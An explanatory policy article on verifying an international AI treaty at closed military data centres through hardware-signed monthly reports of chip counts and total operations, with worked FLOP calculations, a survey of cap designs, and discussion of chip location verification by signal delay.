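# Hardware attestation of total computing in military facilities closed to AI treaty inspectors

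## What would a closed military facility report, and to whom?

Hardware attestation of total computing is a proposed way to verify a treaty on artificial intelligence at sites that inspectors may not enter. Advanced AI systems need large numbers of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, so many proposals for international limits on AI rely on counting or monitoring them. A treaty of this kind might well let inspectors into commercial data centres but not military ones. Secure hardware inside a military data centre would instead report how many chips the site holds and how much computing they have done, without revealing anything about what the computing was for.

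A military data centre with 20,000 AI chips might send a rival state a short signed message each month, listing only the site, the number of chips, and the total number of operations the chips performed that month. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, a round figure for a modern data-centre chip, the facility can perform at most 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 5.2 × 10²⁵ in a thirty-day month. A reported total of 2.1 × 10²⁵ would then mean that the chips ran at roughly 40% of their maximum. The rival could not tell from the message whether the chips were used to train a language model, sort satellite images or run war games.

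### Terms

An *accelerator*, or chip, is a processor built for AI computation, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in AI data centres. A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers stored in the format computers use for fractions. Totals are in FLOP and speeds in FLOP per second. A *closed facility* is a military or intelligence site whose computing a treaty exempts from routine inspection. The *host state* owns the building and controls everything physical in it. The *verifier*, either the rival state or an international body, receives the report.

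The host's own staff carry the message out of the building, so the verifier uses a *digital signature* to check that they did not change it. The signer holds a secret key, which is a very long number, and publishes a mathematically linked number called the public key. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret key from the public one. A signing algorithm combines the message with the secret key to produce a short string. Anyone with the public key can check that the string matches the message, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed.

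The algorithm usually signs a *hash* of the message, a fixed-length fingerprint (often 256 bits) that a standard function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. The host of a closed facility could also give the verifier the hash of a detailed log and keep the log itself. If the host agreed to show the log in a later dispute, the verifier could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it since.

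An *attestation* is a statement that a device generates about itself and signs with a secret *device key*, which is unique to the device and never leaves it. In the designs closest to this arrangement, the key sits in a *guarantee processor*, a small separate chip that monitors an accelerator and signs statements about it. A party the verifier trusts has to record the matching public keys at the factory. Otherwise, the host could invent devices and sign for them. Another device inside the building would add up the statements from all 20,000 chips and sign the result, called the *aggregate report*.

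A valid signature shows only that someone or something with access to the key signed these exact figures. The device may still have counted wrongly, or the host may have extracted the key, and the host has sole access to the building, the power supply and the chips.

### What goes into the report

| Item | In the report? | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Yes | Confirm a target and its purpose |
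| Number of chips | Yes | Estimate the size of the military's AI effort |
| Total operations | Yes, one figure a month | See how heavily the military uses the site |
| Models | No | Copy them, or look for weaknesses to exploit in war |
| Data | No | Work out intelligence sources |
| Code | No | Learn training methods and find software flaws |
| Users | No | Learn which commands and agencies depend on the site |
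| Timing within the month | No | Spot a surge before an operation |

Leaving out the timing gives only limited secrecy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, points out that a sequence of aggregate attestations may still reveal the cadence of a laboratory's experiments, and that analysts can compare the figures with power consumption, satellite images and hiring. If the total for the 20,000 chips went from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP one month to 4.5 × 10²⁵ the next, the rival would know that something had changed, though not what. A yearly total would make such changes harder to see, but a host could also break a limit for up to a year before the figures showed it.

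The report could go to a joint secretariat or directly to the rival state. Daley imagines a US-China agreement under which a jointly governed technical secretariat receives records of chip use, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for managed access (a visit on negotiated terms) when something looks wrong. At a closed facility the host has ruled out routine visits, so verification would depend more on the records. A secretariat could keep the figures for each site confidential and tell the rival only whether the state as a whole is under its cap, but then the rival has to trust the secretariat. Sending the report straight to the rival removes that need for trust but reveals every figure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes hardware mechanisms as particularly attractive where no third party has everyone's trust, as is likely between military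 rivals.

### Why treaties leave military computing out, and why the exclusion needs a bound

A cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and weapons programmes at once. Daley notes that a monitor checking one training run could therefore learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks lie and which facilities support national-security work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that AI data centres should not share a site with sensitive military facilities, because the risk of leaks would make it much harder to inspect the data centres and track their chips. Separate sites would keep commercial chips away from military secrets but would not address the chips the military itself uses.

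Negotiators have dealt with this kind of problem before by excluding the activity that was hard to verify. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

An unbounded exclusion for military facilities is dangerous for an AI treaty because chips are easy to repurpose. A chip that trains a commercial chatbot will train a military model just as well. If a treaty caps civilian training but not military training, a government can move chips, engineers and whole training runs into an excluded building without breaking any rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that verifying only some data centres reveals nothing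 about activity in the others, and that fear of this activity could keep an AI race between governments going in secret. They think that verifying government and military projects could matter even more than verifying commercial ones.

In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of treaty stability, two states either keep an agreement or race. A race carries some chance of a catastrophe that harms both, and the state that defects first improves its chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie find that if winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and the first defector wins at most 75% of the time, a perceived catastrophe risk of around 10% could be enough to keep both states in the agreement.

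In a rough calculation, the existing balance is worth 1, victory is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. With a 75% chance of winning, defecting is worth 1.125 before the risk of catastrophe is counted, and a risk above about 11% makes it worth less than staying in the treaty. If an unbounded military exclusion let a state build a lead for years before it openly defected, and this raised its chance of winning to 90%, defecting would be worth 1.35, and the risk would have to exceed about 26% before staying in was the better choice. The 90% is invented for illustration, and Aarne and Petrie call their own model simplistic, but it seems right that the bigger the lead a state can build out of sight, the weaker its reason to stay in the treaty. A ceiling on the excluded computing therefore has value even if nobody outside ever learns what the military does with it.

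The monthly reports cover only facilities that the host has declared, so the ceiling does not hold for secret ones. Aarne and Petrie would leave the task of finding those to registries of chips and chip factories, and to intelligence agencies, which would look for unexplained new buildings on satellite images and for old industrial sites that could house a data centre.

### Transparency against security

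The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation of why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises it, a state needs enough transparency to judge whether its adversary is complying, but the access this requires can also expose the adversary's weaknesses, which the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The conflict is sharpest when a state cannot monitor a facility from outside and the facility houses both prohibited and permitted activities, a description that closely fits a military data centre.

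An agreement is possible only if the least disclosure that would satisfy the verifier is no more than the host can accept. Full inspection of a military data centre would almost certainly disclose more than the host can accept. The aggregate report is meant to satisfy both sides by giving the verifier a few figures that bear on the treaty and as little else as possible.

The size of the gap depends partly on the technology. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. AI computing falls between the two. A cluster of thousands of chips is as conspicuous as a factory, but its work is as ambiguous as a fermenter's. This favours a report about totals,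 which describes the physical side of the facility, where a rival can already see a good deal, and leaves out the workload.

Even totals have military value. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the number of chips and their location among the things a verification system could track, and warns that the trade-off is most acute where basic information such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. The monthly message contains this same information. How much it gives away depends on what the rival already knew. If the rival has watched the site's substation and cooling plant by satellite, it probably has an estimate of the chip count, which the report replaces with a firmer number. If the rival did not know that the building held AI chips at all, the first report reveals considerably more.

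Daley proposes a property he calls filterability. It means that the compliance claim should be technically and institutionally separable from everything else a monitor might pick up, and that the inspected state should be able to check what was collected, kept and disclosed. He regards it as conjecture whether anyone can achieve this for frontier computing against a nation-state. He also expects each side's worries to increase the other's. A host that fears what others could infer from its data will release less of it, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which makes the host fear espionage more. A report with only three entries is vulnerable to this from the start, because sceptics in the verifier's parliament can always ask for another entry.

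### The nearest published proposals

Aarne and Petrie come closest to answering this question. They suggest that government or military data centres could be entirely air-gapped (cut off from all outside networks), with only minimal, verifiable statements of compliance leaving the secret side. Their paper is the third part of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, a proposed technology in which a guarantee processor on each AI device makes verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. A secure enclosure, a physical casing that detects, records or responds to opening, protects the processor and the chip together. The first part of the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), already raises the possibility of militaries training models in data centres equipped with flexHEGs and proving which techniques they used to reduce the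 risks.

Aarne and Petrie's idea is very close to the 20,000-chip facility, but they give it only a few sentences, and it differs in two ways that matter. Their statements could cover how a military trained its models, and a guarantee processor needs detailed information about the workload to support such claims. A statement of totals requires less of the hardware and should be easier for a military to accept. Aarne and Petrie consider caps on inputs such as total FLOP relatively feasible, and they think a cap on installed computing could rely on tracking the chip supply chain alone, without flexHEGs. If they are right, the total of operations is the entry that needs special hardware, while supply-chain tracking can help check the chip count.

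The other difference, which counts against the closed facility, is that inspectors cannot check its chips on site. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the secure enclosure to be perfectly tamper-proof, at least at first, against someone with unrestricted access to the device, so they call for inspectors to examine randomly chosen registered chips on site for signs of tampering. Without that safeguard, the arrangement needs either stronger hardware or a substitute, such as sending randomly chosen chips out of the building for examination.

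In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, advocate tamper-resistant safeguards and an infrastructure for monitoring and verifying computing in military AI development across participating nations. They would apply these controls only to military systems, to spare civilian innovation, which reverses the usual assumption that the military should be exempt. Their case rests on a hypothesis, which they say still needs testing, that computing power tracks specific risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally. If it does not, a total of military computing operations is a poor guide to danger. They propose a research direction but no device or report format, and they concede that getting the leading powers to open up their military AI looks insurmountable at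 present.

Simpler equipment may also be an option. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes retrofitted power meters and monitors on the links between chips, which could detect tampering and attest to their own measurements but not to the internal details of a computation. That limitation is a weakness for most treaty purposes, but a military would want it. The board found no consensus on whether any hardware can provide attestation between states. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to completely impossible.

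No published design appears to combine these parts into a complete system for a closed military site that specifies the count, the meter, the sealed hardware and the outgoing message. Some of the parts are much more mature than others.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Diplomacy between the United States and China has not yet covered what closed military facilities would report. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold another AI dialogue in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). By mid-November they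 had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The newest step came from Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement on November 20 that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This goes beyond the understanding that Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Neither the incident channel nor the understanding on human control,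 as the two governments have described them, provides for any reporting by hardware.

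## What can a total of computing prove?

A count of chips limits what a facility can compute, even if nobody measures its operations. The limit comes from one multiplication:

maximum operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time

The example facility's 20,000 chips can perform at most about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days, or 6.3 × 10²⁶ in a year. Chips rarely get near their peak, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% utilisation, the facility's chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

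The verifier also has to know which chip models it is counting, since a newer one may be several times as fast as an older one. One solution is to convert every chip to a common unit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the "H100-equivalent", which is the speed of one Nvidia H100, or 989 trillion operations per second. The example facility would count as about 20,200 H100-equivalents.

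### When the operations total adds something

An operations meter gives the verifier new information only if the treaty permits less computing than the chips could do at full speed. If the treaty allows the site 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, the chips could run at full speed all year without reaching the limit, so the verifier needs only the chip count. If the treaty allows 10²⁶ FLOP a year, the site could use up its allowance in 58 days at full speed, or in 145 days at 40% utilisation, so the chip count alone can't show whether the site complied.

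To break a cap of 4 × 10²⁶, the host would have to average more than 63% of peak over a whole year, which is hard for most AI work. A verifier could decide that this is unlikely enough and do without the meter, but it would then be assuming that the host's engineers can't sustain that average.

Scher and colleagues use the same multiplication in reverse to decide how many chips their draft treaty can safely leave unmonitored. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require monitoring of those above 10²² FLOP, and exempt clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from monitoring. The researchers calculate that 16 H100s, running at half of peak speed with 8-bit numbers, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of such a cluster could in principle break the ban, but only very slowly.

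A closed facility that relied on its chip count alone to satisfy the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would have to be very small. At full speed, about 32 of the example's chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. About 320 could perform 10²⁵, and about 32,000 could perform 10²⁷.

### Three kinds of cap

| Rule | What the verifier needs | Can the aggregate report check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips | The number and type of chips | Yes, without the operations total |
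| Cap on operations per year | The operations total, unless the chips could not reach the cap at full speed | Yes |
| Cap on any single training run | The operations used by each run | Only if everything the state computed during the period adds up to less than the cap |

All three also depend on the host having no large stock of undeclared chips. For a cap on chips, checking this is nearly all the verifier has to do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a limit on the computing power a state owns does not depend on how the state uses it. The verifier can ask the state to declare what it owns and then look for clusters it left out.

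Most of the numerical limits in published proposals apply to single training runs or to processing speed, rather than to total computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. All four ban training runs above a certain size, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two also cap processing speed. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would prohibit anything above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Anthony Aguirre anything above 10²⁰. The example facility, at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, would be illegal under Miotti's limit and legal under Aguirre's, though Aguirre would require a licence. A chip count is enough to establish either result.

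None of the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list caps the operations a site may perform in a year. This matters for the closed facility because a yearly cap is the rule that most clearly needs an operations meter. Negotiators might still want one, since it would let a military keep a large reserve of chips for a crisis while promising to use them lightly in peacetime. The weakness is that the host would still have the chips if it withdrew from the treaty. In the example facility, with a yearly cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the host could perform a full year's allowance in the two months after withdrawal. A cap on chips would limit the host's computing both before and after withdrawal.

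Government rules have also used per-model and per-cluster figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a European Union rule that gives developers extra duties if they train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It also describes a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, that covered clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. Both rules relied on companies to report their own figures, so a military site with a working meter would be measured more strictly than commercial developers were under them.

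If a cap limits single runs to 10²⁵ FLOP and a state's facilities together performed less than that while a run was under way, the run cannot have exceeded the cap, but a higher total doesn't show whether it did. The total can still be useful for checking the looser limits. At full speed, the example facility would take about 19 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so its chip count alone rules out a run of that size within a year, provided that the run stays in the building. The report is useless for checking the 10²⁴ limit, which the facility could break in about 35 hours at 40% utilisation.

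In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for the possibility that developers can spread the training of a large model over several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a host could do a tenth of a prohibited run in the closed facility and the rest elsewhere. Splitting the run would evade a per-run limit that the verifier checked site by site, but not a national cap on operations, because the cap applies to the combined total from all sites.

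### What the verifier cannot tell from the total

Suppose the facility reports 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a month. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total could be one training run about five times that size. It could instead be 2,100 experiments of 10²² FLOP each, or inference (running a finished model). A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, needs roughly 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations to process each token (a word or piece of a word), so the same total would cover about 150 trillion tokens. Any of these uses might serve logistics, intelligence analysis or weapons design.

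Some important activities use too little computing to show up in the total. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of models that already existed when the treaty began to 10²³ FLOP. The example facility could do that much in three and a half hours at 40% utilisation. A 1% metering error in its monthly total of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be about twice the limit.

The total also leaves out computing done elsewhere. If the host trains a model in a civilian data centre and carries it into the closed building, the monthly report includes only the operations needed to run or adapt the model there.

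How the host divides its computing can matter as much as the amount. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI developers that split their computing between serving customers, improving capabilities and safety research. In this model, quadrupling the computing used for capability research doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. If a military did all its AI research in the closed facility and raised the share of operations used for capability research from a quarter to all, it would progress twice as fast without changing the total it reports.

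A slightly longer report could deal with part of this problem. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier checking a ban on certain kinds of AI development can first establish how much computing went to development and then examine only that part, without confirming every claim about other uses. One method is to lock chips into "fixed sets", small groups that are impractical for large-scale training. If the host locked 15,000 of its 20,000 chips, the remaining 5,000 could perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of large-scale training in a year. The verifier would get a much tighter limit on training without metering anything, but the military would have to disclose one more number and could no longer connect its chips as it likes.

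### Which operations count

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. AI developers often use 16 bits per number (FP16) or 8 bits (FP8). An 8-bit number is less precise, but an H100 can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. If the example's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second refers to 16-bit numbers and its chips behave like H100s, switching to 8 bits raises the yearly maximum from 6.3 × 10²⁶ to about 1.3 × 10²⁷. That would exceed the generous cap of 7 × 10²⁶, so the verifier would need the operations meter. A treaty that relies on the chip count should therefore use the peak speed for the fastest format the chip supports.

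The treaty also has to specify how to add up operations in different number formats. Scher and colleagues propose using the higher of the raw number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. An 8-bit operation then counts as one full operation, so the host gains no extra allowance by using less precise numbers.

An alternative is to weight each operation by its number of bits. Scher and colleagues define Total Processing Performance, a measure of chip speed, in this way. For an H100 it comes to 989 × 16 = 15,824, and it hardly changes if the chip runs twice as many operations with half as many bits each. A bit-weighted cap would be simpler to administer because the facility would have the same ceiling in either format, but it would permit twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. If a model trains almost as well with 8-bit numbers, the host gets nearly twice as much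 useful training from the same allowance. For this reason, the "whichever is higher" rule seems safer.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, so the military could do more every year under a fixed cap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level halved every 8.4 months, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. After three years at that rate, a cap of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would allow training that would have needed about 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. The confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the gain over three years could range from about 6-fold to 256-fold.

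Other estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an improvement of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual pairs of models and found a median of about 10 times a year, but the pairs ranged from 2 to 400 times, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues also work, is at the high end. It forecasts about 20 times over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The table shows how each of these rates would affect a fixed cap over three years.

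| Estimate | Yearly gain | Gain under a fixed cap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 8.4 months | 2.7× | 20× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 8–216× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10× | 1,000× |
| MIRI, central expectation | 20× | 8,000× |

It is unclear whether any of these rates would apply to a facility under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over a decade, but this paper estimates that the improvement could be only 20-fold for very small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. A state confined to small runs might therefore benefit much less from new methods. However, developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were doing large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that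 under a lasting limit on computing, researchers might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of the improvement may come from better data. If so, a military could get more from the computing it is allowed by bringing in better data from outside.

To hold the facility's capability roughly constant, negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap. With a halving time of 8.4 months, the cap would have to fall from 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years, equivalent to shrinking the facility from 20,000 chips to about 1,000. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise concludes that limits on training runs must come down once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below them. Few militaries would welcome a treaty that took away nearly all their computing in three years. In Scher and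 colleagues' draft, a technical body can lower the limits on training at once in an emergency, but after thirty days either the United States or China could block the change by withholding consent.

Some regulators are under pressure to raise their thresholds instead. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the largest training runs keep growing. A threshold meant to single out the largest models has to rise as they grow, even though one meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to fall as methods improve.

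Even a fixed cap on installed computing removes one source of growth. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that installed computing doubles every six months, or grows 64-fold in three years. Combined with the 20-fold gain from better methods, this growth could increase an unrestricted military's effective computing about 1,250-fold. Under a fixed cap, the increase would be only 20-fold.

### Do aggregate figures say enough?

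A serious objection to reporting only totals is that many of the rules governments might want concern how developers build and use AI. A treaty could, for example, require a military to test each new model for its ability to help make weapons of mass destruction, or forbid it to train a model for a certain kind of attack. Neither the total number of operations nor the split between training and inference would show whether the military had obeyed. To check such rules, a verifier needs evidence about individual workloads and must be able to examine some of it later. On this view, a verification system that collects only totals is a poor investment because it cannot check compliance with the rules that matter most.

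However, the verifier does not need to know what the models were for if the treaty limits only quantity. If the military may own at most 20,000 chips, or perform at most 10²⁶ FLOP a year, then the count or the total is direct evidence of compliance.

The disagreement is fairly easy to settle for any particular rule. The objection holds for rules on testing, purpose and behaviour, and usually for rules on single training runs, while the reply holds for caps on chips and yearly operations. It is harder to say whether such a cap would make anyone safer. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect verification of a limit on operations would not show that the limit achieves its purpose, and that this question needs a separate analysis.

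The best evidence on whether a cap on total computing would limit the AI a military can secretly build is mixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress among the most capable models came mainly from more computing. Over the period it studied, training computing at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements in method shared by all developers made training only about 7.5 times as efficient. This suggests that a cap would do a good deal to stop a military from secretly building the world's most capable model. But the computing required for more modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, so a cap would do little to prevent a dangerous ability that a modest model can provide. The study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the balance may be different for current systems.

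The cap on chips has another advantage over limits on training. Aarne and Petrie observe that a state with more computing could run more AI research assistants, which would find better algorithms, and those algorithms would produce better assistants. A limit on training runs does not restrict this feedback loop, because running the assistants is inference. A cap on all the computing in a state's data centres would at least slow the loop.

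Aarne and Petrie believe that supply-chain tracking is enough to verify a cap on chips. If they are right, a treaty with such a cap could drop the operations total from the monthly message. The military would no longer reveal how heavily it uses the site, and nobody would have to build a meter that two rival states both trust. Reporting the total is worth these drawbacks only if negotiators want to let a military own more computing capacity than it is allowed to use.

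## How could the chips be counted and located?

Counting the chips in a closed facility would begin at the factory, where the manufacturer installs a device key in each chip and a trusted party enters the matching public key and the chip's model in a registry. When the host sends 20,000 chips to the example facility, the registry lists their public keys under that site.

To count the chips, the verifier picks a long random number, called a challenge, and sends it into the building. Each chip signs the challenge with its device key. A device in the building checks the signatures against the public keys listed for the site and counts each matching key once.

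Because nobody can predict the challenge, the host can't reuse replies it recorded from chips it has since moved. Crossing off each key stops one chip from answering for a missing one, and listing each key under a single site stops the host from counting a chip twice. All this assumes that the host has not extracted any keys. Because of that risk, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead.

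The tally is a minimum, because the host could unplug some chips before the challenge arrives. The 50 chips that did not respond therefore matter more than the 19,950 that did. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the chips break down each month and the verifier accepts the host's breakage reports without checking. The host could then move 200 working chips to another building each month, or 2,400 a year, and report them as broken. A safer rule would keep every registered chip in the count until the host hands over the broken chip.

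### What current chips support

Data-centre chips already on sale can do much of this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how modern AI chips prove their identity with a unique cryptographic key embedded in each device. Nvidia runs a public online service that supplies the certificates needed to check these proofs. The service already provides part of the registry, but it doesn't record where each chip should be, and a rival state might not want an American company to run it.

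Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that runs a small program on each server. According to Nvidia's summary, the service can confirm cryptographically that a GPU is authentic and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. It offers this check on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Intel's documentation (2026), however, describes remote attestation of H100 and B200 chips, singly or in groups, when they run in confidential-computing mode, which shields a workload from the rest of the server.

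The Fleet Intelligence program has an offline mode that writes its data to local files, according to the instructions for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence Agent*. Staff at a site with no internet connection could carry those files out. But Nvidia's authenticity check uses an online service, so the host would have to take the signed evidence to that service or run an equivalent inside the building.

The program also collects far more than a military would want to hand over. Converge Digest, a trade publication, lists chip utilisation, memory bandwidth, power draw and temperatures among the program's measurements. Nvidia has published the source code, so the host could at least see what the program collects and remove everything except the proof of identity.

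A treaty between the United States and China would need the same functions in Chinese chips. Each side would also want its own observers present when the other side's factories install the keys.

### Location from signal delay

A signed reply shows that a chip was working after the challenge went out, but the chip could have been anywhere. Satellite navigation doesn't help much, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares several methods and finds those based on signal delay the most promising.

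The verifier sets up trusted *landmark servers* at known positions. A landmark sends a challenge to the chip, the chip signs it and replies, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre.

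| Round-trip time | Maximum distance in vacuum | Maximum distance in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 milliseconds | 1.5 km | 1 km |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 15 km | 10 km |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |

The host can delay a reply, but it can't send one before the challenge arrives. So a chip can seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, as long as its key never leaves the chip.

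Suppose a landmark is 30 km from the example facility along a straight fibre. The signal's round trip takes 0.3 milliseconds. If network equipment and the chip's own processing add 1 millisecond, the landmark measures 1.3 milliseconds, and the limit on the chip's distance becomes 130 km at the speed of light in fibre. A cautious verifier would use the vacuum figure, 195 km, because the host might have a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. The extra millisecond adds 100 km to the first limit and 150 km to the second.

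With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each and conclude that the chip is where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies two technical difficulties: converting a delay into a distance, and combining the distances from different landmarks into one position.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this method. The researchers timed signals between a rented cloud machine and measuring stations with published positions, then checked whether the results fitted the machine's true site and 11 decoy data-centre locations around the world. The timings fitted the true site and ruled out nine of the decoys, but the other two remained possible. One of the 169 stations that responded also recorded a time too short for its listed position,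 which the researchers attributed to an error in the listing. A treaty would need stations whose positions both sides had checked.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of the method at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels that distance and back in roughly 0.2 milliseconds. Such a check could show that chips had not gone to another country, but not whether they were in the declared military building or in an undeclared warehouse a few kilometres away.

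### Sites with no outside connection

A military data centre may well be air-gapped, in which case a landmark on the internet can't reach its chips. Staff could carry the challenge in and the replies out, but the delay would then be too long to locate the chips usefully. If each trip took half an hour, the delay would show only that the chips were within 540 million km, more than three times the distance to the Sun.

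One substitute is a landmark at the perimeter fence, connected by a cable that carries only challenges and signed replies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a landmark very close to the device could give a very precise location. But a signal takes only 0.01 milliseconds to travel by fibre to a chip 1 km from the fence and back, and if the chip's response time varies by 0.1 milliseconds, the uncertainty is as much as 15 km. The guarantee processor would therefore need dedicated circuits that reply after a nearly constant delay. Because computing a signature takes time, the chip and the landmark could first exchange a few random bits very quickly, and the chip could sign a record of the exchange afterwards, a technique called distance bounding. The bigger problem is that the cable breaks the air gap, so the host would have to be sure that nothing else could travel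 along it.

The verifier could instead put a sealed beacon inside the building. Inspectors would install it once and confirm its position. The beacon would then time the replies from all 20,000 chips over the internal network and release only the count. The air gap would stay intact, but the host could load the beacon and the chips onto trucks and move them together. To prevent this, the beacon could erase its keys if it detected movement, or it could reply to a landmark at the fence, in which case only one device, instead of 20,000, would need a link to the outside.

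The simplest substitute is a single visit, in which inspectors could count the chips after installation but before the military loads anything secret. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly recommend locating the chips at one point in time and then tracking them with security cameras or on-chip mechanisms. They think physical inspections could start immediately, but on-chip location probably needs better protection against tampering. The count becomes less useful as the host replaces chips, unless inspectors can also examine the replacements, perhaps at the gate.

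The beacon, installed during such a visit, seems the best fit for a closed facility because it requires only one entry and no permanent connection. It is also the least mature option, since it needs a tamper-responding device that the host can't fool even while having sole possession of it for years.

### Coordinates as targeting data

A military has good reason to object to reporting its chips' locations, because an enemy could use the coordinates to aim an attack. In a war, a data centre used to analyse intelligence or plan operations would be an obvious target for missiles or sabotage.

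The location check may add little to this danger at a site the host has declared, because the rival already has the address and an internet landmark with an error of 32 km is useless for aiming a missile. A landmark at the fence could reveal more, because a timing error of 0.001 milliseconds corresponds to only 150 metres. The rival could use such precise timings to learn which building on a large base holds the chips, or whether they are spread over several bunkers.

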